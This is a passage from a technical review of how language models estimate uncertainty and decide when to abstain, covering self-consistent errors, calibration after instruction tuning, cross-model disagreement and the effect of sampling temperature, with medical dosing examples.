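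The votes did carry some information, since average confidence with the question alone was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. Comparing different models also failed to catch every error. In four groups of three models, all three chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of questions without added information and 6.5% with simple retrieval.

The exact rates depend on who judges the risk. The first radiologist marked 33% of the options as high-risk, while a second marked 69%, and they agreed on only 60% of them. The second radiologist's labels would probably have given a higher rate of dangerous overconfidence.

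### From choosing an answer to setting a dose

A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, and a radiologist can mark the dangerous options in advance. A dose can be wrong by a harmless amount or a fatal one, and the same error can be harmless for one patient and serious for another. Counting votes ignores these differences. Suppose a model gives 20 answers for a dose, and software treats each different number as a separate option, with five options available:

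| Answers | Confidence from votes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mg 19 times, 50 mg once | 0.89 | 9.8 mg |
| 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 mg, four times each | 0.10 | 0.14 mg |

With a limit of 0.80, the software accepts the first set and rejects the second, although every answer in the second would give nearly the same dose. The first set is safe only if 5 mg is correct and the software uses the majority answer instead of picking one of the 20 at random.

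A program that recommends treatment therefore needs separate checks for the type of treatment and the dose. It can require agreement among votes on the drug and how to give it, because mistakes in those choices can't be measured by size. For the dose, it needs a limit in units that matter to the patient, such as Street's 2 units of insulin, and the limit may need to be stricter for overdoses than for underdoses.

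Conformal prediction can handle quantities by using the size of past errors as the score. Suppose an app has estimated the carbohydrate in 19 weighed meals, and its 18th-smallest error was 25 grams. If it estimates 60 grams for a similar new meal, the interval from 35 to 85 grams has a 90% chance of containing the true amount. At 10 grams per unit of insulin, that interval corresponds to doses from 3.5 to 8.5 units, and the app could decline to recommend a dose because the range is too wide.

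Comparing past estimates with weighed meals would reveal consistent errors that spread does not, such as Claude's underestimates for the cheese sandwich, and the interval would widen to account for them. But the guarantee covers only how often the true amount falls outside the interval, not by how much. The remaining 10% could include an estimate that is 200 grams too high, so a dosing program would also need a maximum dose or another limit on the worst case.

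In its simplest form, this method gives every meal an interval of the same width. A developer could make the intervals narrower for meals with consistent answers by dividing each past error by the spread of the answers for that meal. This would help only if meals with more varied answers tended to have larger errors.

### The work that deferral creates

Each deferred case takes up someone's time. In 1,000 outpatient cases like those of Vazhentsev and colleagues, the model would make about 276 errors. If deferring 400 cases raises accuracy on the rest by 15 percentage points, about 75 errors remain among the 600 answered cases and about 200 are among the deferred ones. A doctor would review two cases for every error found, compared with 3.6 if the model deferred cases at random. With perfect uncertainty estimates, the model would defer only the 276 errors.

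The total workload could still be large. The outpatient dataset covers five years and averages about 1.8 million records a year, so reviewing 40% of them would mean 720,000 reviews a year. If each took two minutes, they would take 24,000 hours, roughly the working time of 14 full-time doctors. Rushed reviewers would also miss some errors, so fewer errors would be prevented than deferred.

Deferring only part of a case can reduce this work. Vazhentsev and colleagues also let the model withhold individual diagnosis codes while keeping the rest of the record. This greatly improved accuracy, but accuracy is a lenient measure here, because a program that assigned no codes would get about 45 of the 50 codes right. On a stricter measure that focuses on codes the patient really has, withholding 10% of the decisions helped. Withholding many more made the results worse, because the model discarded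 too many correct codes.

A low deferral rate can mean that a model is failing to defer questions that need a clinician's attention. Machcha and colleagues had human annotators check Qwen models, which would have sent a clinician only seven of the 49 incomplete questions, although 38 needed attention. A program that deferred all 38 would send most of its users' questions to a clinician. For many of those questions, asking for the missing fact, such as a test result, would take less time than a full review. In the MedAbstain test, models could abstain but had no way to ask for that fact.

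## Wrong answers that a language model repeats every time

A system that abstains when repeated answers disagree will let through any wrong answer that a model gives every time. Claude's estimate for the cheese sandwich was one such answer, and so were the dangerous options that won unanimous votes on radiology questions. The law of total variance explains why more samples don't solve the problem. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) expresses the epistemic part of the variance as the variance of an answer's probability across different settings of a model's weights. Asking one model the same question a thousand times uses the same weights each time, so this part is zero by construction, even on questions the model can't answer reliably.

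Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.97. The within-model variance, which is the variance in whether a sample gives that answer, is 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.03. If a second model gave the same wrong answer with probability 0.10, the variance between the two models' probabilities would be about 0.19. Sampling only the first model, however many times, cannot measure this larger variance.

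### When one model's spread reflects ignorance

A good reply to this argument is that variation within a model need not match any randomness in the world. The drug sotorasib has only one target. When a model sometimes named the wrong one, the variation came from gaps in what it had learned, but the formula assigns all of it to the aleatoric part.

A well-calibrated model varies its answers in this way systematically. Calibration means that answers with a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, show that for a fully calibrated model

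average entropy of the predictions = aleatoric uncertainty + epistemic uncertainty.

The aleatoric part is the entropy that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities. The epistemic part is the information about the answer that the question contains but the model's prediction misses. Suppose every question has one definite answer, and a calibrated model always gives one candidate answer a probability of 70% and another 30%. The aleatoric part is then zero, so the whole entropy of 0.61 is epistemic. Resampling cannot separate epistemic uncertainty from ambiguity in the question, but a system that only has to decide whether to abstain may not need to separate them, because both make a wrong answer more likely.

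Calibration would also make repeated errors rare. If a calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 99%, 15 samples will all agree 86% of the time, but only 1% of such answers will be wrong.

Language models are close to calibrated after their initial training, in which they only learn to predict text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that nearly all such base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated over the meanings of their sampled answers, as long as they answered directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to correct the calibration of 45 public models and reduced their average prediction loss by less than 0.34%, so there was little to correct.

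Most people use models with further training, though, and that training can damage the calibration. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), training on instructions and human preferences makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested one model, OLMo-2, at each stage of its training by asking it to produce answers with stated frequencies. The total variation distance from those frequencies rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. Randomising on request is different from being unsure about a fact, and base models were not reliable at it either, but the steady increase suggests that each stage distorts how often a model samples each answer.

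*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well calibrated GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, was on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Students in a graduate course had collected 50 of the model's answers to each question. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time, whereas a calibrated model would be wrong at most about 20% of the time. GPT-4.1 also agreed with itself more than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini did, but was no more accurate. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would inflate the error rate, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

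*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes fixing this problem in training by rewarding a model when the agreement in meaning among its sampled answers matches its accuracy. This would restore the match that abstaining on disagreement depends on, at least for questions like those in the training set.

Even if a model is calibrated, abstaining when its samples disagree can fail under distribution shift, because calibration holds only on average. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to each of its answers to 1,000 medical questions, and 900 are right. It may have answered 846 of 900 questions about common diseases correctly (94%), but only 54 of 100 about rare ones. At a clinic that treats only the rare diseases, 46% of the model's answers would be wrong, even though its samples would agree as often as before.

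### Errors that survive 15 samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that resampling misses. They recorded a model's answer at temperature 0, which always selects the most likely token, and then drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all had the same meaning as the first, they called it a self-consistent error. A model can meet this definition even if it sometimes gives a different answer. If it gives a particular wrong answer in 95% of samples, it has a 46% chance of giving that answer 15 times in a row.

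One study tested nine open models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 200 varying errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 50 varying and 100 self-consistent. The large model is wrong half as often, but resampling can expose only a third of its errors, compared with two-thirds of the small model's. Today's best models are much stronger than these nine, and the trend may not continue in them.

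Tan and colleagues then compared several ways of detecting errors. One detector asks the model whether its own answer is true. Another, called a probe, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and learns from answers that the researchers have labelled right or wrong. The table averages the AUROCs over four models and two sets of questions:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
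|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Same-set probe plus a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Other-set probe plus a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition, because the researchers selected them for having no spread across repeated samples. If all the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones have an entropy of zero, the only answers that look uncertain are right, and the AUROC is 0.46. The other detectors also did worse on these errors, which is more informative because they do not use repeated samples. Even the probes, which use the model's internal activity, were worse at telling self-consistent errors from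 right answers.

The last two rows show Tan and colleagues' proposed remedy. A second model processes the question and the first model's answer, a probe computes a score from the second model's internal activity, and the software takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The second model processes the answer only once, which takes much less computation than drawing 15 samples. For answers from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.84 or 0.85, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.88. The best choice was a larger model from a different developer. However, the method needs labelled examples and access to both models' internal activity, and companies do not provide this access for most commercial models.

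### How reasoning concentrates wrong answers

Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes these errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training too, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. A user can turn reasoning on or off in the Qwen3 models without changing the weights, which avoids this problem.

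Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models in both modes, along with four other open models. Each answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general knowledge problems eight times at temperature 0.6, which gave 74,944 answers in total. The main measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical:

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong. If four of them are 12 and two are 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six were the same and 0 if all six were different.

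| Problems | 8 billion parameters, reasoning off | On | 32 billion parameters, reasoning off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics competition) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

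Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the main evidence is that all ten are in the same direction. One alternative explanation is that the model solves the easier problems when it reasons, leaving only those with a tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. Reasoning still raised the index in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

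Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems with fewer than half the answers right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A user therefore sees far fewer wrong answers with reasoning on, but the samples disagree less about those that remain. Agreement was still informative with reasoning on, though moderately less so. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one. The title's claim that self-consistency "never notices" is too strong.

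Althoubi also tried to improve on majority voting by giving more weight to answers that looked more confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, so even a signal that ranks answers well may change very few decisions. Althoubi recommends testing such signals by the decisions they change as well as by AUROC, and reporting both how often wrong answers coincide and how often all answers agree. Researchers should also compare any new signal with answer length, which alone reached an AUROC of 0.97 in one case.

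### Extra inputs that separate the two uncertainties

In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) try to recover an epistemic part of the uncertainty without changing the weights. Their prompts contain a small dataset, such as 15 inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input. The epistemic part here is uncertainty about the rule that produced the examples. Jayasekera and colleagues assume that the model predicts as a Bayesian statistician would, by averaging over all the rules that could fit the examples. The law of total variance then applies to the possible rules instead of the weights, and the variance between rules need not be zero.

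Nobody can list the rules that a language model implicitly averages over, so the method uses extra inputs. The software samples the model's answer to one of these inputs and adds the pair to the prompt as if it were another example. It then measures the variance remaining in the prediction for the original input, and averages this variance over different sampled answers.

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. The next toss has a total variance of 0.25. Knowing which probability is correct would leave a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the true aleatoric part, so the epistemic part is 0.16. The software then adds one imagined toss to the prompt. After an imagined head, the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.82, and after an imagined tail it falls to 0.18. Either way, a variance of 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15, remains. One toss removes only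 some of the uncertainty about the coin, so 0.15 is an upper bound on the aleatoric part. Subtracting it from 0.25 gives 0.10, a lower bound on the epistemic part.

The software tries several extra inputs and keeps the one that leaves the least variance, because that gives the tightest bounds. It rejects inputs that shift the average prediction, since imagined answers contain no new information. In the coin example, the average of 0.82 and 0.18 is still 0.5. The software also shuffles the examples and averages the results, because a Bayesian prediction would not depend on their order. These steps bring the model's predictions closer to Bayesian ones but do not guarantee that they are Bayesian.

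Jayasekera and colleagues tested the method on a game with five buttons, each of which pays out with a fixed probability. The player has 200 trials to find the best one. In each trial, the software presses the button with the highest value of

predicted payout + α × variance.

Here the variance is a bonus that encourages exploration, the opposite of a spread penalty. One version used the total variance and the other used the estimated epistemic variance. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters at α = 5, over ten runs. Regret is the average loss per trial compared with always pressing the best button, and it cannot exceed 0.2:

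| Payout probability (best button, others) | Average regret, total variance | Epistemic variance | Regret in worst three runs, total variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 0.100 | 0.124 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
| 70%, 50% | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.199 | 0.140 |
| 80%, 60% | 0.151 | 0.092 | 0.195 | 0.135 |

Exploring by epistemic variance was more consistent: every run pressed the best button in the last 100 trials, while seven or eight of the ten runs with total variance never did. The last row shows why. The best button pays out 80% of the time and has a variance of 0.16, while the others pay out 60% of the time and have a variance of 0.24. Even a player who knew these probabilities exactly would score the best button at 0.8 + 5 × 0.16 = 1.6 and the others at 0.6 + 5 × 0.24 = 1.8, and would keep pressing the wrong ones. Epistemic variance shrinks as the trials accumulate,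 so the bonus disappears.

Epistemic variance had a smaller advantage at α = 2. Its worst runs were again better than those of total variance, and its average was better in two of the three settings. In the third, the paper reports an average regret of 0.035 for total variance. That cannot be right, because three of the ten runs averaged 0.198, which alone would bring the overall average to 0.059. A standard rule that uses no language model, only each button's average payout and number of presses, had better worst runs than epistemic variance in five of the six settings.

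The method has a more basic limit for self-consistent errors. It divides the variance that a model already shows, so the epistemic part can never exceed the total. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the total and the epistemic part are both zero. The imagined answers also come from the same weights that produced the error. Jayasekera and colleagues also used the epistemic part to distinguish unfamiliar question sets from familiar ones. The AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 over six pairs of question sets and was below chance for three of them. In their test of abstention, the aleatoric estimate worked better than total uncertainty.

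### Varied prompts and added context

Asking the same question in different words is a remedy that takes less computation. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared a base version of Llama 2 with a version trained for chat. The base model was already well calibrated on each wording, so rewording did little to improve its calibration. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording, so samples from a single prompt would have understated how much they could vary.

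When Ding shuffled the options for 48 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content across the different orders for only 35% of them, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement among its repeated answers had therefore come from the position of an option. Shuffling the options between samples would make this dependence show up as disagreement. But every version of the prompt still goes through the same weights, so the model will still repeat errors that don't depend on wording or order.

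Added context can correct such a belief by supplying information that the weights lack, such as the packet label for the sandwich. Misleading context can have the opposite effect, as the search report did for the chest question in the radiology test.

### Disagreement between different models

A second model has different weights, so it can supply the between-model variance that resampling leaves out. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use only the text of the answers, which makes their method suitable for commercial models. They calculate

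epistemic uncertainty = similarity among a model's own answers − similarity to other models' answers.

If a model's answers all have the same meaning (a similarity of 1) and their average similarity to other models' answers is 0.4, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.6. Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Two answers from each of the five models were a better basis for abstention than ten answers from one model. Comparison with other models was most useful where resampling one model fails. Among the 5% of answers with the least spread, wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones, and this difference shrank as a model's own answers became more varied.

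The models must be about equally capable, since a weak second model would disagree with many right answers and cause needless deferrals. They must also be truly different, which is hard to achieve with little computation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. Models that separated halfway lost an estimated 63% of the disagreement found between fully independent models, and separating after 90% of training would lose about 82%. Adding small trainable components to one finished model, a popular shortcut, reduced disagreement even further.

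Even independently trained models can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In a small test by Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them.

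Voting among many models does not remove errors that most share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer was often outvoted.

Tan and colleagues report a more encouraging figure, which may not conflict with these results because it is measured over a different set of questions. A larger Llama model consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Those questions include ones that the Llama model answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. If the Llama model were wrong on 16% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be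 0.16 × 0.60, or 9.6%. Free-text answers also leave more ways to be wrong than four options do.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines both factors in one measure. Two models each answer a question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers. The measure counts the pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer. If one model gives a particular wrong answer four times and the other gives it three times, the count is 12.

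The rate of shared errors determines whether a second model makes a system safe enough. Suppose a model gives confident and dangerous answers to 8% of questions, as the radiology models did on average, and the system abstains whenever a second model disagrees. If the second model repeats 9.6% of those errors, the system still gives dangerous answers to about 0.8% of all questions. If it repeats half of them, the figure is 4%. Agreement between the two models looks the same in both cases, so a developer has to measure the rate of shared errors on questions with known answers from the field where the system will be used.

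## How sampling temperature changes the spread

Street sampled his carbohydrate estimates at a temperature of 0.01, while the test of self-consistent errors used 0.5 and the radiology votes used 0.7. A model's repeated answers usually vary less at lower temperatures, so part of any measured spread comes from this setting.

For each possible next token, a language model computes a score z. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

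pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and T is the temperature. A very high T makes all the tokens almost equally likely, and at T = 0 the highest-scoring token gets the whole probability, as *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) explains. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give an equivalent recipe that starts from the probabilities at T = 1. Raise each of them to the power 1/T, then divide by their total.

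Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 1. Setting T = 0.5 squares these to 0.64 and 0.04, which become 0.94 and 0.06 when rescaled to sum to 1. Setting T = 2 takes the square roots of the original probabilities, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33.

| Temperature | Likelier token | Other token | Entropy | Chance that five draws all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 74% |
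| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 14% |

The scores are the same in every row, so only the temperature changes the entropy. An app that abstains when the entropy is above 0.4 would abstain at T = 1 but answer at T = 0.5. An abstention limit is therefore valid only at the temperature where the developer set it.

### When a new limit is enough

Mattei and Loureiro show that, for a single prediction, raising the temperature never changes which option is most likely and never lowers the entropy. It also never lowers most other reasonable measures of uncertainty.

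If every question has only two possible answers, changing the temperature also leaves the questions in the same order from most to least certain, so the developer only has to adjust the minimum probability the leading answer needs before the system acts. A minimum of 0.90 at T = 1 gives the same decisions as 0.988 at T = 0.5 or 0.75 at T = 2.

This repair fails in practice at very low temperatures because almost no spread is left to measure. At T = 0.1, the less likely token in the example has a probability of about one in a million. Twenty samples would agree on nearly every question, whatever the limit.

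The dropout rate similarly scales the spread of dropout predictions. In the one-weight network, raising the rate from 10% to 20% after training multiplies the standard deviation by 1.5. To have the same effect, a limit of 3 would have to rise to 4.5, and a penalty weight of 1.5 would have to fall to 1.

Once questions have more than two possible answers, temperature can also change their order. The table shows the entropy of three questions, assuming that the probabilities at T = 1 are calibrated:

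| Answers at T = 1 | Chance that the leading answer is wrong | Entropy at T = 0.25 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.40, twelve at 0.05 | 60% | 0.03 | 0.83 | 2.16 |
| One at 0.60, one at 0.40 | 40% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One at 0.75, ten at 0.025 | 25% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.14 |

Only T = 0.5 ranks the three questions by their chance of error. At T = 1, the many unlikely answers to the third question make it look more uncertain than the second. At T = 0.25, those answers almost disappear, and the first question looks nearly certain even though its most frequent answer is usually wrong. Changing the limit can't fix this, because any limit that blocks the first question at T = 0.25 also blocks the second, which is safer. The best temperature depends on how a model spreads its probability over wrong answers, which may differ by topic.

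Raising the temperature doesn't solve self-consistent errors. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.97 at T = 1 and has one alternative, 15 samples all agree 63% of the time. At T = 2, they all agree only 9% of the time. But samples disagree just as often when the more likely answer is right, so the extra disagreement doesn't help distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

### Fitting the temperature to past cases

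Developers of classifiers often take cases with known outcomes and choose the temperature that gives those outcomes the highest overall probability. This brings the model's probabilities closer to its actual accuracy. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.94 on many two-way questions but is right only 80% of the time. A temperature of 2 turns 0.94 into 0.80. An abstention rule based on how harmful an error would be could then use the 0.80 directly.

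The method needs past cases that include some errors. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the model got every test case right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model appear completely certain about everything. A hospital that tests a good model on 30 questions could easily run into this. One safeguard they describe is to keep the fitted temperature at 1 or above, so the adjusted model is never more confident than the original.

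### Why whole answers behave differently

The results for single predictions do not carry over fully to text, because the software applies the temperature to one token at a time. Reshaping the probabilities of whole answers would require an infeasibly large sum over every possible text. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which lowering the temperature can increase the entropy. The first token is an almost even choice, 51% to 49%. After the likelier token, the second is again almost even, while after the other it is 99% certain. Lowering the temperature makes the likelier first token more common, so more answers reach the almost even second choice. The entropy falls from 1.07 at T = 1 to 1.05 at T = 0.5, then rises to 1.08 at T = 0.1. The effect is small here, and they leave open whether it matters in real models.

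Token-by-token sampling can also change which answer is the most common. Suppose a model begins a dose calculation in one of two ways. The first has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to 20 mg. The second has a probability of 0.6 and leads to 30, 35 or 40 mg with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If each choice is a single token, the answers are distributed like this:

| Temperature | 20 mg | 30 mg | 35 or 40 mg |
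|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 72% | 11% |

A majority vote would select 20 mg at the higher temperature and 30 mg at the lower one. The predictions appear to agree much more at the lower temperature, but neither result shows which dose is right.

In models that reason before they answer, most of the variation arises during the reasoning. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether posts break the company's rules. Once a model had written out its reasoning, the probability of its final label was usually close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning often already contained the conclusion. They therefore sampled several lines of reasoning and averaged the probabilities. If seven of ten put the chance of a violation at 0.99 and three put it at 0.01, the average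 is about 0.70. A developer who looked only at the probability of the final label in each sample would conclude that the model was nearly certain every time.

### Which temperature gives the best warning

Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of temperature matters in *Monte Carlo Temperature*. They tested four older open models, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, on four sets of questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and biology. For each question they drew five answers at a temperature between 0.1 and 1.0 and calculated several measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy. They judged whether the model was right from a separate answer, always drawn at 0.1, so changing the temperature of the five answers changed the uncertainty measures but not the errors to be detected.

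The best temperature varied by model and task. With Falcon-40B, semantic entropy performed best at 0.6 on trivia questions and at 0.3 on arithmetic problems. With a smaller Falcon model, it performed best at 1.0 on the same trivia questions. Cecere and colleagues compared the measures by AUROC, which depends only on how the questions rank. Rescaling every spread would not change the AUROC, so changing the abstention limit cannot correct these differences.

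Their remedy is to draw each of the five answers at a different temperature. Despite the name "Monte Carlo", the experiment involved no random choice of temperatures, since it drew five values without replacement from a list of five: 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for Falcon-40B. The third column of figures uses the fixed temperature that did best on average for other models and question sets:

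| Questions | Best fixed temperature | Mixed temperatures | Best average temperature | Random fixed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| BioASQ (biology) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The arithmetic row shows that a temperature that works well on other tasks can do poorly on a new one. The temperature that did best elsewhere gave an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.77 for the best temperature on arithmetic. Mixing temperatures across the five answers avoided the worst results because some of the answers always came from a suitable temperature.

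Over all the models, question sets and measures, the mix fell 3.77% short of the best fixed temperature. The temperature that did best on average fell 5.34% short, and a random one 5.85%. These are relative differences, so a 3.77% shortfall from an AUROC of 0.80 is 0.03. The three figures probably overstate the shortfall, because Cecere and colleagues picked the best temperature using the same questions they scored it on, so some of its lead will be luck.

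The effect of mixing temperatures also depends on the measure. For semantic entropy, the published average shortfalls are 3.0% for the mix, 5.1% for the temperature that did best on average and 6.8% for a random fixed temperature. Another of the five measures is based on asking the model whether its answer is true, rather than on counting disagreement. For that measure, the mix fell 9.2% short and a random fixed temperature 6.5%. Mixing therefore seems to help methods based on spread and to harm at least one other method.

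Sampling at a mix of temperatures still requires a limit set on past cases, and that limit applies only to the same five temperatures. Cecere and colleagues did not test medical dosing, larger models or models that reason at length.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested whether changes in entropy over the course of a solution predict whether it is right. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote one step-by-step solution to each of 300 school mathematics problems. After each step, Zhao sampled five completions and calculated the entropy of their final answers. Solutions in which the entropy never rose from one step to the next were right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the others.

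That comparison used completions at a temperature of 0.7, where the gap in accuracy was 21.9 percentage points. The gap was 23.1 points at 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5 and 14.4 at 1.0. It was largest at the lowest temperature and smaller at 0.5 than at 0.7, so these figures don't show the pattern Zhao suggests, in which a low temperature understates uncertainty and a high one adds unrelated noise. Much of the difference between temperatures could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the main result (9.5 to 34.3 points) includes all four gaps, and the gap ranged from 5.2 to 13.8 points in a check with three random seeds.

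The signal remained useful at every temperature tested, likely in part because it depends on whether entropy rises, and multiplying every entropy by the same factor would hardly affect that. The size of the total drop in entropy was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right.

### Accuracy after voting is a different target

Much of the research on temperature is about getting more right answers from repeated samples. A temperature that helps with this can still be a poor choice for deciding when to abstain.

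In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied majority votes on mathematics problems. Single answers became less accurate as the temperature rose. With enough samples, however, the majority answer became more accurate, often up to a temperature near 1.0. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower.

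At a higher temperature, a vote can need many more samples to identify the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, and the more probable one has a probability of 0.70 at a low temperature and 0.55 at a high one. A majority vote of five samples picks that answer 84% of the time at the low temperature but only 59% at the high one, where reaching 84% takes about 100 samples. Raising the temperature is worthwhile only if it makes the right answer the most probable one more often and the budget allows enough samples to identify it.

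Li and colleagues propose adjusting the temperature during sampling. If the two most common answers among the first samples are nearly tied, their method lowers the temperature by 0.1. If one is far ahead, it raises the temperature. In a test on harder mathematics problems, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 40 samples per problem, this raised accuracy from 51.8% to 53.2%, averaged over ten starting temperatures. At the best starting temperature, accuracy rose only from 54.9% to 55.1%.

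This adjustment could be harmful in a system that also uses the votes to decide when to abstain. It lowers the temperature when the early answers disagree, so the later answers will tend to agree more on the questions where disagreement was a warning. A developer who wants to use both the adjustment and abstention could calculate the spread from the first few answers, before the temperature changes.

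Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied a third target, the chance that at least one of several answers is right. They tested four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The best mix of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples. Most of that advantage disappeared once they tuned a single temperature to the number of samples. Spreading the samples evenly over the temperature range did slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature but required no tuning.

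A correct answer among several is useful when software can recognise it, for instance by running a program against tests, but no such test exists for a proposed insulin dose. The result is therefore not evidence for or against the finding by Cecere and colleagues that mixed temperatures improve the warning signal.

Orly and colleagues found that on some questions, a model was always wrong at a temperature of 0 but often right at a temperature only slightly higher. A near tie between two answers could produce this pattern. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.51 and the right one 0.49, the model always gives the wrong answer at T = 0 and gives each about half the time at T = 1. This matters for abstention because some errors that look consistent near zero result from the temperature setting, and a few samples at a higher temperature would expose them.

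### Why answers vary near temperature zero

Identical requests often get different answers even at a temperature of 0, when the answers should be identical. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that a temperature of 0 made the generated programs more alike but not identical. The cause was still disputed at the time, and possible causes included rounding in computer arithmetic and the way some models route tokens through different parts of the network.

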